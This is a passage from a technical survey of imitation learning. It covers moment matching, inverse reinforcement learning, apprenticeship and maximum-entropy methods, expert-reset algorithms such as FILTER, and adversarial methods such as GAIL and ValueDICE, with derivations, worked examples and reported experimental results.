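where K is the number of rounds and ε_RL is the error of the reinforcement learning step. If ε_Π doesn't grow with T, misspecification costs only a linear amount. But the squared horizon is still there, attached to the search error, and the gap is linear overall only if ε_RL shrinks like 1/T. This is a good answer in principle. Whether ε_Π is small for a given robot and network is hard to check, because the definition takes the worst case over all policies and rewards.

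### No environment to practice in

A car that has to learn from its own experience why the expert avoids a ditch will drive into the ditch during training. If it trains in an inaccurate simulator instead, it learns to match the expert's moments under the wrong physics.

Swamy and colleagues rewrite the game so that it needs only recordings. They replace f(s, a) in the reward-moment payoff with v(s, a) minus the average value of v at the learner's next state and action. On the learner's own trajectories, the sum over steps telescopes to the value of v at the start. The starting states are the same for expert and learner, so the rollouts drop out of the formula and an off-Q payoff remains. But v acts as an action value and can be as large as T, so the quadratic bound returns.

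A more promising response is to learn a model of the environment and practice in it. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, estimate the reward from the demonstrations and the transition rule from the learner's own reward-free interaction. In their analysis, the amount of interaction needed depends on how complicated the transition rule may be, and it shrinks as the total reward becomes less random. This approach reduces the need for real interaction, but the learner still has to act in the real environment long enough to learn how it works.

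### Moments estimated from a few demonstrations

The bound uses the expert's true moments, but the learner has only averages over n recordings. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the expert's true per-step averages exceeds its recorded value by more than

√(ln(|F|/δ) / (2n)).

This error adds to ε. For ten criteria and 95% confidence, it is 0.51 with ten recordings and 0.05 with a thousand. The formula does not include the horizon T, so the loss stays linear in T. With ten recordings, however, the guarantee is too weak to be very useful.

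Matching the recorded averages can also do harm. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) proves that this matching is suboptimal on a task with two states and two actions. A simplified version of the task shows why. At the first step, one action leads to room A or room B with equal chance, and the other always leads to B. The agent then stays in its room for the rest of the episode, and only room A gives a reward. The expert always takes the first action, but in ten recordings it happens to land in B six times.

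Cloning copies the action that was recorded all ten times, so its gap is zero. A learner that matches occupancies can reproduce the 6–4 split by taking the bad action a fifth of the time. This creates a mismatch of 0.2 at the first step but removes a mismatch of 0.1 at every later step, so over four or more steps the learner fits the recordings better than cloning does. Over 100 steps, it loses 9.9 units of reward.

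Replay estimation, the remedy in that work, executes the recorded expert actions many times in a simulator and matches the smoother averages that result. In the example, repeating the first action would soon reveal the even split. As a second reply, Li and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, whereas the corresponding guarantee for cloning depends on the number of candidate policies. This reduces the number of recordings needed if there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies.

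*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) clarifies where such a saving comes from. It studies a version of the game that gives the policy a bonus for randomness, so that each reward has exactly one optimal policy. With unlimited demonstrations, solving this game is equivalent to fitting the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, as cloning does, but only among the policies that are optimal for some reward in the class. If the environment is deterministic, the equivalence also holds on any finite set of recordings, so any statistical advantage over ordinary cloning has to come from the restriction to those policies.

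## Inverse reinforcement learning

In the moment-matching game, the critic proposes rewards solely to find differences between the learner and the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) began instead with the question of which reward the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They intended it for teaching a skill to a machine and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, optimizes.

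### Many rewards explain the same behavior

The problem has no unique answer. Let V^π(s) be the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward under policy π. If the reward depends only on the state, π is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, π(s)) · V^π(s') ≥ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · V^π(s') for every s and a.

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this condition from the fact that an optimal policy always takes an action with the highest action value. A reward of zero in every state makes both sides zero, so every policy is optimal under it. Every policy is also optimal under a constant reward, which makes all states equally good. In another set of slides, Martin adds that multiplying a reward by five does not change the best behavior.

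Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for all the rewards of state and action that make the expert optimal:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) · V(s') − c(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and c(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others. Adding the discounted value of the next state to r(s, a) gives the action value, V(s) − c(s, a). This equals V(s) for the expert's actions and is no greater than V(s) for any other action.

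The loop task from the previous section shows how different these rewards can look. The expert stays at home and would return at once if it were away. With γ = 0.9, its policy is optimal under each of these rewards:

| State and action | Reward for being at home | Fine for departing from the expert's policy | Bonus for returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, leave | 1 | −1 | −91 |
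| Away, return | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Away, stay away | 0 | −1 | 9 |

Under the last reward, leaving home to collect the bonus loses 91 and gains only 90, because the bonus comes one step later. Now suppose the front door jams, so that an attempt to return succeeds only one time in ten, but every attempt still earns 100. The best policy still stays at home under the other two rewards, but under the last one it leaves and keeps trying the door. A reward that explains the expert perfectly in one environment can therefore lead to quite different behavior in another.

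### Recovering the reward and using it

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward, so more data does not remove the ambiguity. They study experts that optimize a reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such an expert sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often it takes them shows how much worse they are. For such an expert, c(s, a) in the formula above equals log [1 / π_E(a | s)] if the bonus has unit weight, but V remains free.

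This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the reward itself. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy and colleagues note that economists and cognitive scientists often analyze the recovered function, while machine learning researchers more commonly use IRL to imitate or forecast behavior. The wrong reward can be good enough for imitation in the same environment. Any reward in the table would work in the original loop, as long as the learner can exclude uninformative rewards such as zero. Ng and Russell proposed using linear programming to find a reward that makes the observed policy better than its alternatives by the largest possible margin.

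### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the aim of recovering the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum w · φ(s) of k known features with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals

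μ(π) = E_π[Σ_{t≥0} γ^t φ(s_t)],

so the policy's expected reward is w · μ(π). These are the moments of the previous section, for a reward class of weighted sums. If μ(π) lies within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's feature expectations μ_E, then

|w · μ_E − w · μ(π)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂ ≤ ε

for all allowed weights, including the true ones. The method alternates between rewards and policies to get that close.

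1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on a list.
2. Find the weights, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If this margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

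When the method stops, no allowed weights make the expert more than ε better than every policy on the list. At least one policy on the list is therefore within ε of the expert under the true reward. A person can inspect the list and choose a policy, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

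Suppose the expert drives in the left lane in 70% of episodes and in the right lane in the rest, and the features are the shares of time in each lane. The first policy on the list always drives on the right. The weights that favor the expert over this policy by the largest margin reward the left lane and penalize the right, and the optimal policy for that reward always drives on the left. No weights now favor the expert over both policies. Drawing the left-lane policy with probability 0.7 and the right-lane policy otherwise matches the expert exactly, although the optimal policy for the last reward never uses the right lane.

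Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²), times a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the loss per step, so the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss per step doesn't grow with the effective horizon. The number is large, though: about 12,000 for ten features, a loss of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence.

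In practice, far fewer can be enough. In a highway simulator, Abbeel and Ng gave one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, ran 30 rounds and picked a policy by inspection. In the aggressive style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. In the careful style, the demonstrator was never in collision and the learner was 0.01% of the time. Lane choice matched less closely: in the aggressive style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%.

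### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching is ambiguous, because many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. They choose the distribution P over paths ζ that has the greatest entropy, −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ), among all those that match the expert's feature expectations. Entropy is highest when all paths are equally likely, so this choice adds no preference that matching the features doesn't require.

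Take a deterministic environment first. Let f(ζ) be the features added up along a path and f̃ their average over the demonstrations. The probabilities must sum to 1, and Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) must equal f̃. With a multiplier λ for the first constraint and a vector of multipliers θ for the second, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) vanishes when

−log P(ζ) − 1 + λ + θ · f(ζ) = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives

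P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. This also accommodates imperfect demonstrators, who sometimes take an inferior path.

The weights come from maximum likelihood. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the gradient of log Z(θ) is the model's own average of f. Therefore

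∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the expert's features minus the learner's. If the expert uses the left lane more than the learner does, the weight on the left lane rises. At the maximum the features agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and because L is concave, gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lesser peak.

For the driver who picks the left lane 70% of the time, let f be 1 in the left lane and 0 in the right. At θ = 0 the learner drives on the left half the time, so the gradient is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. θ then rises to ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, where the learner also picks the left lane 70% of the time and the gradient is zero. The mixture is therefore replaced by one reward and one stochastic policy.

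When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential by the transition probabilities. This approximation assumes that the randomness has little effect on behavior. The number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon, so they use two passes instead of listing every path. The backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state, which determines the action probabilities. The forward pass computes how often the learner visits each state. Both passes require known transition probabilities and must be repeated for each update of θ.

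They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. For 7,403 held-out trips with known start and destination, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.7% for the best competing IRL model and 72.4% for the fastest route. The gain over the other IRL model is small. A more distinctive advantage is that one set of weights worked for all destinations, even though each destination creates a different decision process.

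### What a small reward class saves

Swamy and colleagues call one benefit of IRL "policy space structuring": the learner considers only policies that are at least approximately optimal under some reward in the class. This can greatly reduce the number of policies to consider. Abbeel and Ng tested their method, apprenticeship learning, on a 128-by-128 grid with four moves per cell, which allows 4^16,384 deterministic policies. The reward depended on only 64 numbers, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. Their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than a learner that copied the recorded action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere.

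The comparison somewhat favored the apprenticeship learner, which also had an exact planner and the transition rule. Having the transition rule partly explains why it needed few demonstrations.

The advantage of inverse reinforcement learning also disappears if the reward class is too rich. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for all others. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues found that planning over a shorter horizon than the expert's often gives better imitation when demonstrations are scarce. They attribute this to a shorter horizon inducing a simpler set of policies, which reduces overfitting. Their error bound includes both this reduction and the error added by planning less far ahead.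 Their explanation requires restricted rewards, because with unrestricted rewards every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward at every horizon.

### Reinforcement learning inside the loop

The drawback of IRL is that step 4 of apprenticeship learning requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round. Planning may be fast if the transition rule is known, as with a road map, but otherwise the learner has to explore. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting within half the best achievable total reward takes on the order of |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of steps. For two actions and 50 steps, that is about 10^15. Methods with learned discriminators can update the policy a little at a time, and inverse soft Q-learning avoids the inner loop by learning action values and deriving the reward from them,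 but neither approach removes the need for exploration in general.

The learner can avoid much of this exploration by starting its practice in states from the demonstrations, which makes the number of interactions per round polynomial. Swamy and colleagues call these starts expert resets and develop two algorithms that use them.

MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) trains a separate policy for each step, from the last to the first. For step t, a simulator places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step. The learner tries a random action, then follows the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends. Using many such trials, MMDP picks the policy for step t that best matches the expert's moments. Each step involves only one new decision, so it requires on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, times a logarithm that depends on the sizes of the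 policy and reward classes.

No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains one policy for all steps. It starts from an expert state at a random step, takes a random action, and follows the current policy to the end of the episode. It then uses the accumulated results to improve the policy with a no-regret update.

However, either algorithm can lose on the order of εT² when its average training error is ε, and Swamy and colleagues construct tasks where this happens. The learner trains in states the expert reaches, but when it later runs from the ordinary start, an early mistake can take it to states the expert doesn't reach.

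Cloning has a bound of the same order, but MMDP still has an advantage in practice. Swamy and colleagues consider a corridor with three rows, where the learner should stay out of the bottom row and the expert always walks along the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down a row with probability 0.1, and its later policies go straight. Cloning trains the first policy to go straight, like the expert, and the learner loses 9.9 units of reward on average over 100 steps. MMDP learns from its rollouts to move up at the first step, so a slip at step 2 only takes it to the middle row and loses no reward.

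### FILTER

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) mixes the two ways of starting. With probability α, a practice episode begins in an expert state, and otherwise the learner practices on states from its own rollouts. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives something close to standard IRL. If the error from expert states is ε and the matching error from the ordinary start is ε_RL, some policy found during training satisfies

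J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(εT², ε_RL T).

The bound gives the better of the two guarantees, but it doesn't show that training on the mixture makes either error small. Swamy and colleagues say they could not prove much more.

They tested FILTER on simulated walking tasks and on mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross. With 25 demonstrations, cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so they made these harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found strong policies faster than moment matching without resets in four of the five environments. For walking, starting half the practice episodes from expert states worked best, perhaps because the learner also has to practice getting up to speed. In the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, starting every episode from an expert state worked best. Using only expert resets has a quadratic worst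 case, so this result suggests that the worst case was not the main obstacle in the mazes.

Expert resets require a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a physical robot usually cannot do. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the policy on a mixture of expert data and the learner's own experience. They show that the inner loop only has to find a policy that competes with the expert under the current reward, not the best possible policy. Their methods needed significantly less interaction than standard IRL on simulated control tasks. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) reports a similar speedup from placing expert transitions in the learner's memory and using the expert's next action to estimate how good an expert state is.

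A learner that stays near the expert collects little experience of recovering from mistakes, which is a drawback when it also has to build a model of the environment. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) adds a second policy that explores, using imagined rollouts to find states that matter for recovery and where the model is uncertain. The experience this policy collects improves the model that the main policy uses. With the same amount of interaction, the method imitated the expert better than competing methods on simulated control and robot-arm tasks, and its model covered recovery better.

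### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Expert resets make practice efficient, assuming the learner's policy class contains the expert. Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning Without Compounding Errors* that, without further assumptions, no efficient IRL algorithm learns a competitive policy in the worst case. In their later work on misspecification, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the underlying construction, which comes from reinforcement learning research. For any C up to 2^T, there is a class of C policies that excludes the expert, and a family of tasks with two actions per state. Any algorithm that reliably finds a policy within 1/4 of the optimum needs on the order of C queries, which can be about a billion for T = 30.

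The queries can go to an expert that reports its action values, or to a simulator that can start in any state and returns the true reward. Better resets alone therefore cannot solve the problem.

Policy completeness, discussed in the previous section, makes efficient IRL possible when its error ε_Π doesn't grow with the horizon. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that efficient algorithms with resets then avoid compounding errors. Unlike realizability, this condition doesn't require the learner to reproduce the expert's actions. But they acknowledge that it ignores whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. It therefore doesn't capture cases such as a cliff, where no policy can recover.

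Misspecification also affects where the learner should start practicing. If a humanoid robot cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball, practicing from a point next to the rim doesn't help, and it would do better to learn a layup. The algorithm GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) can therefore start from states in other recordings, such as a robot's own imperfect attempts. In theory, these recordings help most when they cover the states that the best policy in the learner's class visits.

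Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR outperformed FILTER and IRL without resets, and was the only interactive method that solved the maze. However, its starting states came from an optimal policy for the blocked maze, so they already lay along a working route. The experiment confirms that good starting states help, but it doesn't show how a learner would get them for a task that no available policy can yet do.

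In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examine a different assumption, about what the learner can represent. They prove that a class containing the true reward is not enough in general for efficient imitation over more than one step. This doesn't contradict the linear bound for reward moments, because that bound doesn't limit how much the learner practices. A class containing the expert's action values is enough if the learner can query the expert in the states it reaches.

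Their algorithm, OVI, matches on-Q moments one step at a time, from the first step to the last. The states at each step depend only on the policies for earlier steps, so those states stay fixed while the learner trains on them. The number of queries grows polynomially with the horizon and logarithmically with the number of candidate value functions. In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and a value-based method without queries, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

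OVI's guarantee depends on querying the expert. Viano and colleagues prove that if the learner has only recordings of the expert and a class containing the expert's action values, the data it needs can grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policy class. IRL lies between these cases, since its learner can practice in the environment but cannot ask the expert what to do there.

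## Adversarial imitation learning

Standard IRL solves a reinforcement learning problem for every reward function it tries. Ho and Ermon questioned the need for this computation when the learner only needs a policy. Their alternative, GAIL, trains a policy together with a classifier, called the discriminator, in small steps. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, and the policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

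### From inverse reinforcement learning to a classifier

GAIL starts from a version of IRL that includes an entropy bonus, like the maximum-entropy method. Let d_E and d_π be the discounted occupancies of expert and learner, scaled to sum to 1. The causal entropy H(π) is the average of log [1 / π(a | s)] over the pairs that π visits. IRL looks for the reward r that solves

max_r { E_{d_E}[r] − max_π (E_{d_π}[r] + H(π)) − ψ(r) }.

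This reward is high for the expert and low for the best competing policy. The convex penalty ψ(r) keeps the reward from overfitting to a few recordings.

Moving the inner maximum outside its minus sign turns it into a minimum over π. The whole expression is then concave in r and convex in the occupancy d_π, so the minimum and the maximum can trade places:

min_π { −H(π) + max_r ( Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s, a) − d_π(s, a)] · r(s, a) − ψ(r) ) }.

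IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore amounts to matching the learner's occupancy to the expert's, and the penalty on the reward determines how the mismatch is measured. With no penalty, the maximum over rewards is infinite unless the two occupancies are equal. If the penalty is zero for rewards in a class F and infinite for all others, the mismatch is the largest gap in expected total reward between expert and learner over F, as in apprenticeship learning.

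GAIL allows any positive reward function and uses the penalty

ψ(r) = E_{d_E}[r − log(1 − e^{−r})],

which grows without limit as the reward for the expert's behavior approaches zero. In the inner maximum, the expert's average reward cancels, which leaves

max_{r>0} ( E_{d_E}[log(1 − e^{−r})] − E_{d_π}[r] ).

Now let D(s, a) = 1 − e^{−r(s, a)}, which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the full objective is

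min_π max_D { E_{d_E}[log D(s, a)] + E_{d_π}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π) },

where λ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. The terms with D are the log-likelihood of a classifier that gives each pair a probability D of coming from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the learner, so D and 1 − D trade places in their formulas.) Generative adversarial networks have the same objective: one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

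### The discriminator as a density ratio

For each state–action pair, the best discriminator maximizes d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D). The derivative d_E/D − d_π/(1 − D) is zero at

D*(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / [d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)].

The odds D*/(1 − D*) therefore equal the density ratio d_E/d_π, so a classifier can estimate this ratio from samples even though both occupancies are unknown.

Suppose a learner imitates a driver who spends 70% of the time in the left lane and 30% in the right, and the discriminator's only input is the lane. If the learner splits its time evenly, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 for the left lane and D = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 for the right. The table adds the rewards, −log(1 − D), and shows how these values change as the learner changes.

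| Learner's time in left lane | D, left | D, right | Reward, left | Reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.470 |
| 70% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.438 | 0.750 | 0.575 | 1.386 |

A learner that fully optimized the rewards in the top row would always drive on the left, and the next discriminator would then give the right lane a higher reward. This is why GAIL changes the policy only a little at a time. Once the occupancies match, the reward is the same in both lanes, so the final discriminator is useless for training a new policy from scratch.

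The best discriminator achieves a log-likelihood of 2 · JS(d_E, d_π) − log 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is the average of KL(d_E ‖ m) and KL(d_π ‖ m), where m = (d_E + d_π)/2. Apart from the entropy bonus, GAIL therefore minimizes this divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancies.

### The training loop

The practical algorithm represents the policy and the discriminator as neural networks and repeats the following steps:

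1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its rollouts.
2. Update the discriminator by a gradient step that raises log D on the expert's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Give each pair in the rollouts the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), and estimate each action's value from the rewards that follow it.
4. Update the policy by a policy-gradient step, with the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies.
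5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

### Which behaviors the learner keeps

Among the usual divergences, the choice affects which policy is best only when the learner can't match the expert exactly. Suppose an expert passes a tree on the left and right equally often, and the learner has only two possible policies. One always passes on the left. The other uses both sides equally but hits the tree 20% of the time.

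| Learner | KL(expert ‖ learner) | Jensen–Shannon | KL(learner ‖ expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | Infinite | 0.216 | 0.693 |
| Uses both sides, hits the tree 20% of the time | 0.223 | 0.075 | Infinite |

The KL divergence from expert to learner, which cloning applies to actions, heavily penalizes dropping anything the expert does, so it favors the learner that sometimes hits the tree. The reverse KL divergence, from learner to expert, heavily penalizes anything the expert never does, so it favors the learner that always passes on the left. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693. In this example, it is lower for the learner that uses both sides, as long as that learner hits the tree less than half the time.

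The choice of reward determines which divergence the learner minimizes. With the best discriminator, the log-odds reward log D − log(1 − D) equals log(d_E/d_π), whose average over the learner's own pairs is −KL(d_π ‖ d_E). This reward is minus infinity for hitting the tree, where D is 0, while GAIL's reward there is zero. An unbounded penalty makes sense for a crash, but it also applies to harmless behavior that the expert never shows.

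### Bounds in the effective horizon

Xu and colleagues, in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compare cloning and GAIL in terms of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Suppose rewards have size at most 1. If the KL divergence between the expert's and learner's actions, averaged over the expert's states, is at most ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2√2 · √ε / (1 − γ)².

If instead the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their occupancies is at most ε, the gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). The first bound grows quadratically with the effective horizon and the second linearly, but again only if each method's ε stays the same.

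The GAIL bound assumes that the discriminator can be any function and has access to the true occupancies. With finite samples, an unrestricted discriminator is unreliable. In a continuous space, two samples almost never share a point, so it can separate them perfectly even if they come from the same distribution. Xu and colleagues therefore also analyze discriminators from a limited class 𝒟 with outputs between −Δ and Δ. They measure the mismatch by the largest difference between the expert's and learner's averages of the same function in 𝒟, much as in moment matching.

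Their main assumption is that the true reward is a weighted sum of discriminators in the class, r = c_0 + Σ_i c_i D_i. Let ‖r‖_𝒟 be the smallest possible value of Σ_i |c_i|. Then with high probability

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ‖r‖_𝒟 / (1 − γ) · (policy-class error + estimation error + optimization error).

A richer discriminator class makes ‖r‖_𝒟 smaller but the estimation error larger. At one extreme, a class of constant functions has no estimation error but cannot distinguish between policies. Xu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they penalized steep discriminators, with moderate penalties leading to better policies than very strong ones or none.

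The bound is too loose to explain GAIL's success with small datasets. One term in the estimation error is 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m), where m is the number of state–action pairs and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With Δ = 1, 95% confidence and 200 pairs, this term alone is about 1.6, while the mismatch can never exceed 2. A reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper raised a separate concern that how well the objective is optimized may matter more in practice than the dependence on the horizon.

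### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward and kept about 50 state–action pairs from each demonstration. The scores below are average total rewards.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
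| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm reaching a target) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest with few demonstrations. Cloning was better on Reacher, even after Ho and Ermon added an entropy bonus to GAIL. They also tried matching moments with linear reward classes, as in apprenticeship learning. This nearly equaled the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, but on Ant it did worse than choosing actions at random. The linear classes probably left out something essential to Ant that GAIL's discriminator can learn.

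GAIL needed a lot of interaction with the environment. On most of the locomotion tasks, it ran for 500 rounds of 50,000 state–action pairs each, or 25 million pairs in total, to learn from as few as 200 expert pairs. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to the amount of interaction the experts needed when learning from the true reward.

### What affects performance

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents, varying over 50 design choices that included the reward, the discriminator and the reinforcement learning algorithm. Their ten tasks covered simulated locomotion and a robot hand that opened doors, hammered nails and turned a pen. Each task had 11 demonstrations.

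GAIL's reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the policy gains by making the episode last longer, whether or not it resembles the expert. In tasks such as Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, this encourages the robot to stay upright. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, but the advantage disappeared when they corrected for episode length. Some of GAIL's early success may therefore have come from this bias toward longer episodes. The bias cannot explain all of that success, because HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length and GAIL still did far better than cloning there.

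Off-policy algorithms, which reuse old rollouts, needed much less interaction than a nearly on-policy one. Observation scaling often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. Ho and Ermon had expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up GAIL considerably, but Orsini and colleagues found that it usually helped little, because the untrained discriminator and value network provided poor training signals and the policy quickly deteriorated. Limiting the discriminator helped on harder tasks, and ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) was often about as effective as methods designed for adversarial training.

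The ranking of the rewards also depended on the source of the demonstrations, with the log-odds reward working best for those by trained agents and GAIL's reward for those by people. With human data, hiding the actions from the discriminator also improved results. People decided when to end their demonstrations, but the learner always had to act for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence works better in this situation. They had only two tasks with human data, though most studies of adversarial imitation have none.

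In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) also tuned a range of algorithms in a common setup. Their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

### ValueDICE and matching without rollouts

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, tried to keep the matching objective while removing the need for rollouts. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from an identity for the reverse KL divergence:

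−KL(d_π ‖ d_E) = min_x { log E_{d_E}[e^{x(s, a)}] − E_{d_π}[x(s, a)] }.

The best x is log(d_π/d_E), up to a constant. The second average still requires rollouts. To remove them, Kostrikov and colleagues use the telescoping substitution from the section on moment matching, x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the learner's action there. This leaves

max_π min_ν { log E_{d_E}[exp(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s_0, a_0)] }.

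The recordings supply s, a, s′ and the starting state s_0, so the learner only has to propose actions in recorded states. The function ν acts as an action value for the reward log(d_π/d_E), which the policy is trained to minimize. ValueDICE therefore needs no separate reinforcement learning algorithm.

Kostrikov and colleagues reported that ValueDICE outperformed cloning from a single trajectory, even without any interaction. With ten trajectories, cloning also matched the expert.

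In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) dispute that the matching objective caused the improvement. They argue that without rollouts, ValueDICE has no guidance in states the expert didn't visit. They prove that with γ = 0 and finitely many states, cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDICE's offline objective. In their experiments, even this version could outperform ordinary cloning, although it ignores every consequence of an action, so looking ahead can't explain the gain. They also prove that, given one trajectory and no interaction, cloning's solution is the only optimum for a different method, which minimizes the total absolute difference between occupancies.

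Li and colleagues offer overfitting as an alternative explanation. When they added weight decay to cloning, it nearly matched the expert after training on one trajectory. Kostrikov and colleagues had given both methods the same regularization, so this result alone doesn't establish that overfitting was the cause. But their cloned policy learned both an action and how much to vary it, and Li and colleagues found that this hurt performance when the two outputs shared the network's hidden layers. The policy Li and colleagues cloned learned only a single action for each state.

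The choice of benchmark also matters. In these locomotion tasks, physics is deterministic and episodes start from nearly the same position, so according to Li and colleagues, cloning doesn't suffer from compounding errors even with one complete trajectory. When they used only some steps from each trajectory, as Ho and Ermon had, ValueDICE failed and did worse than GAIL.

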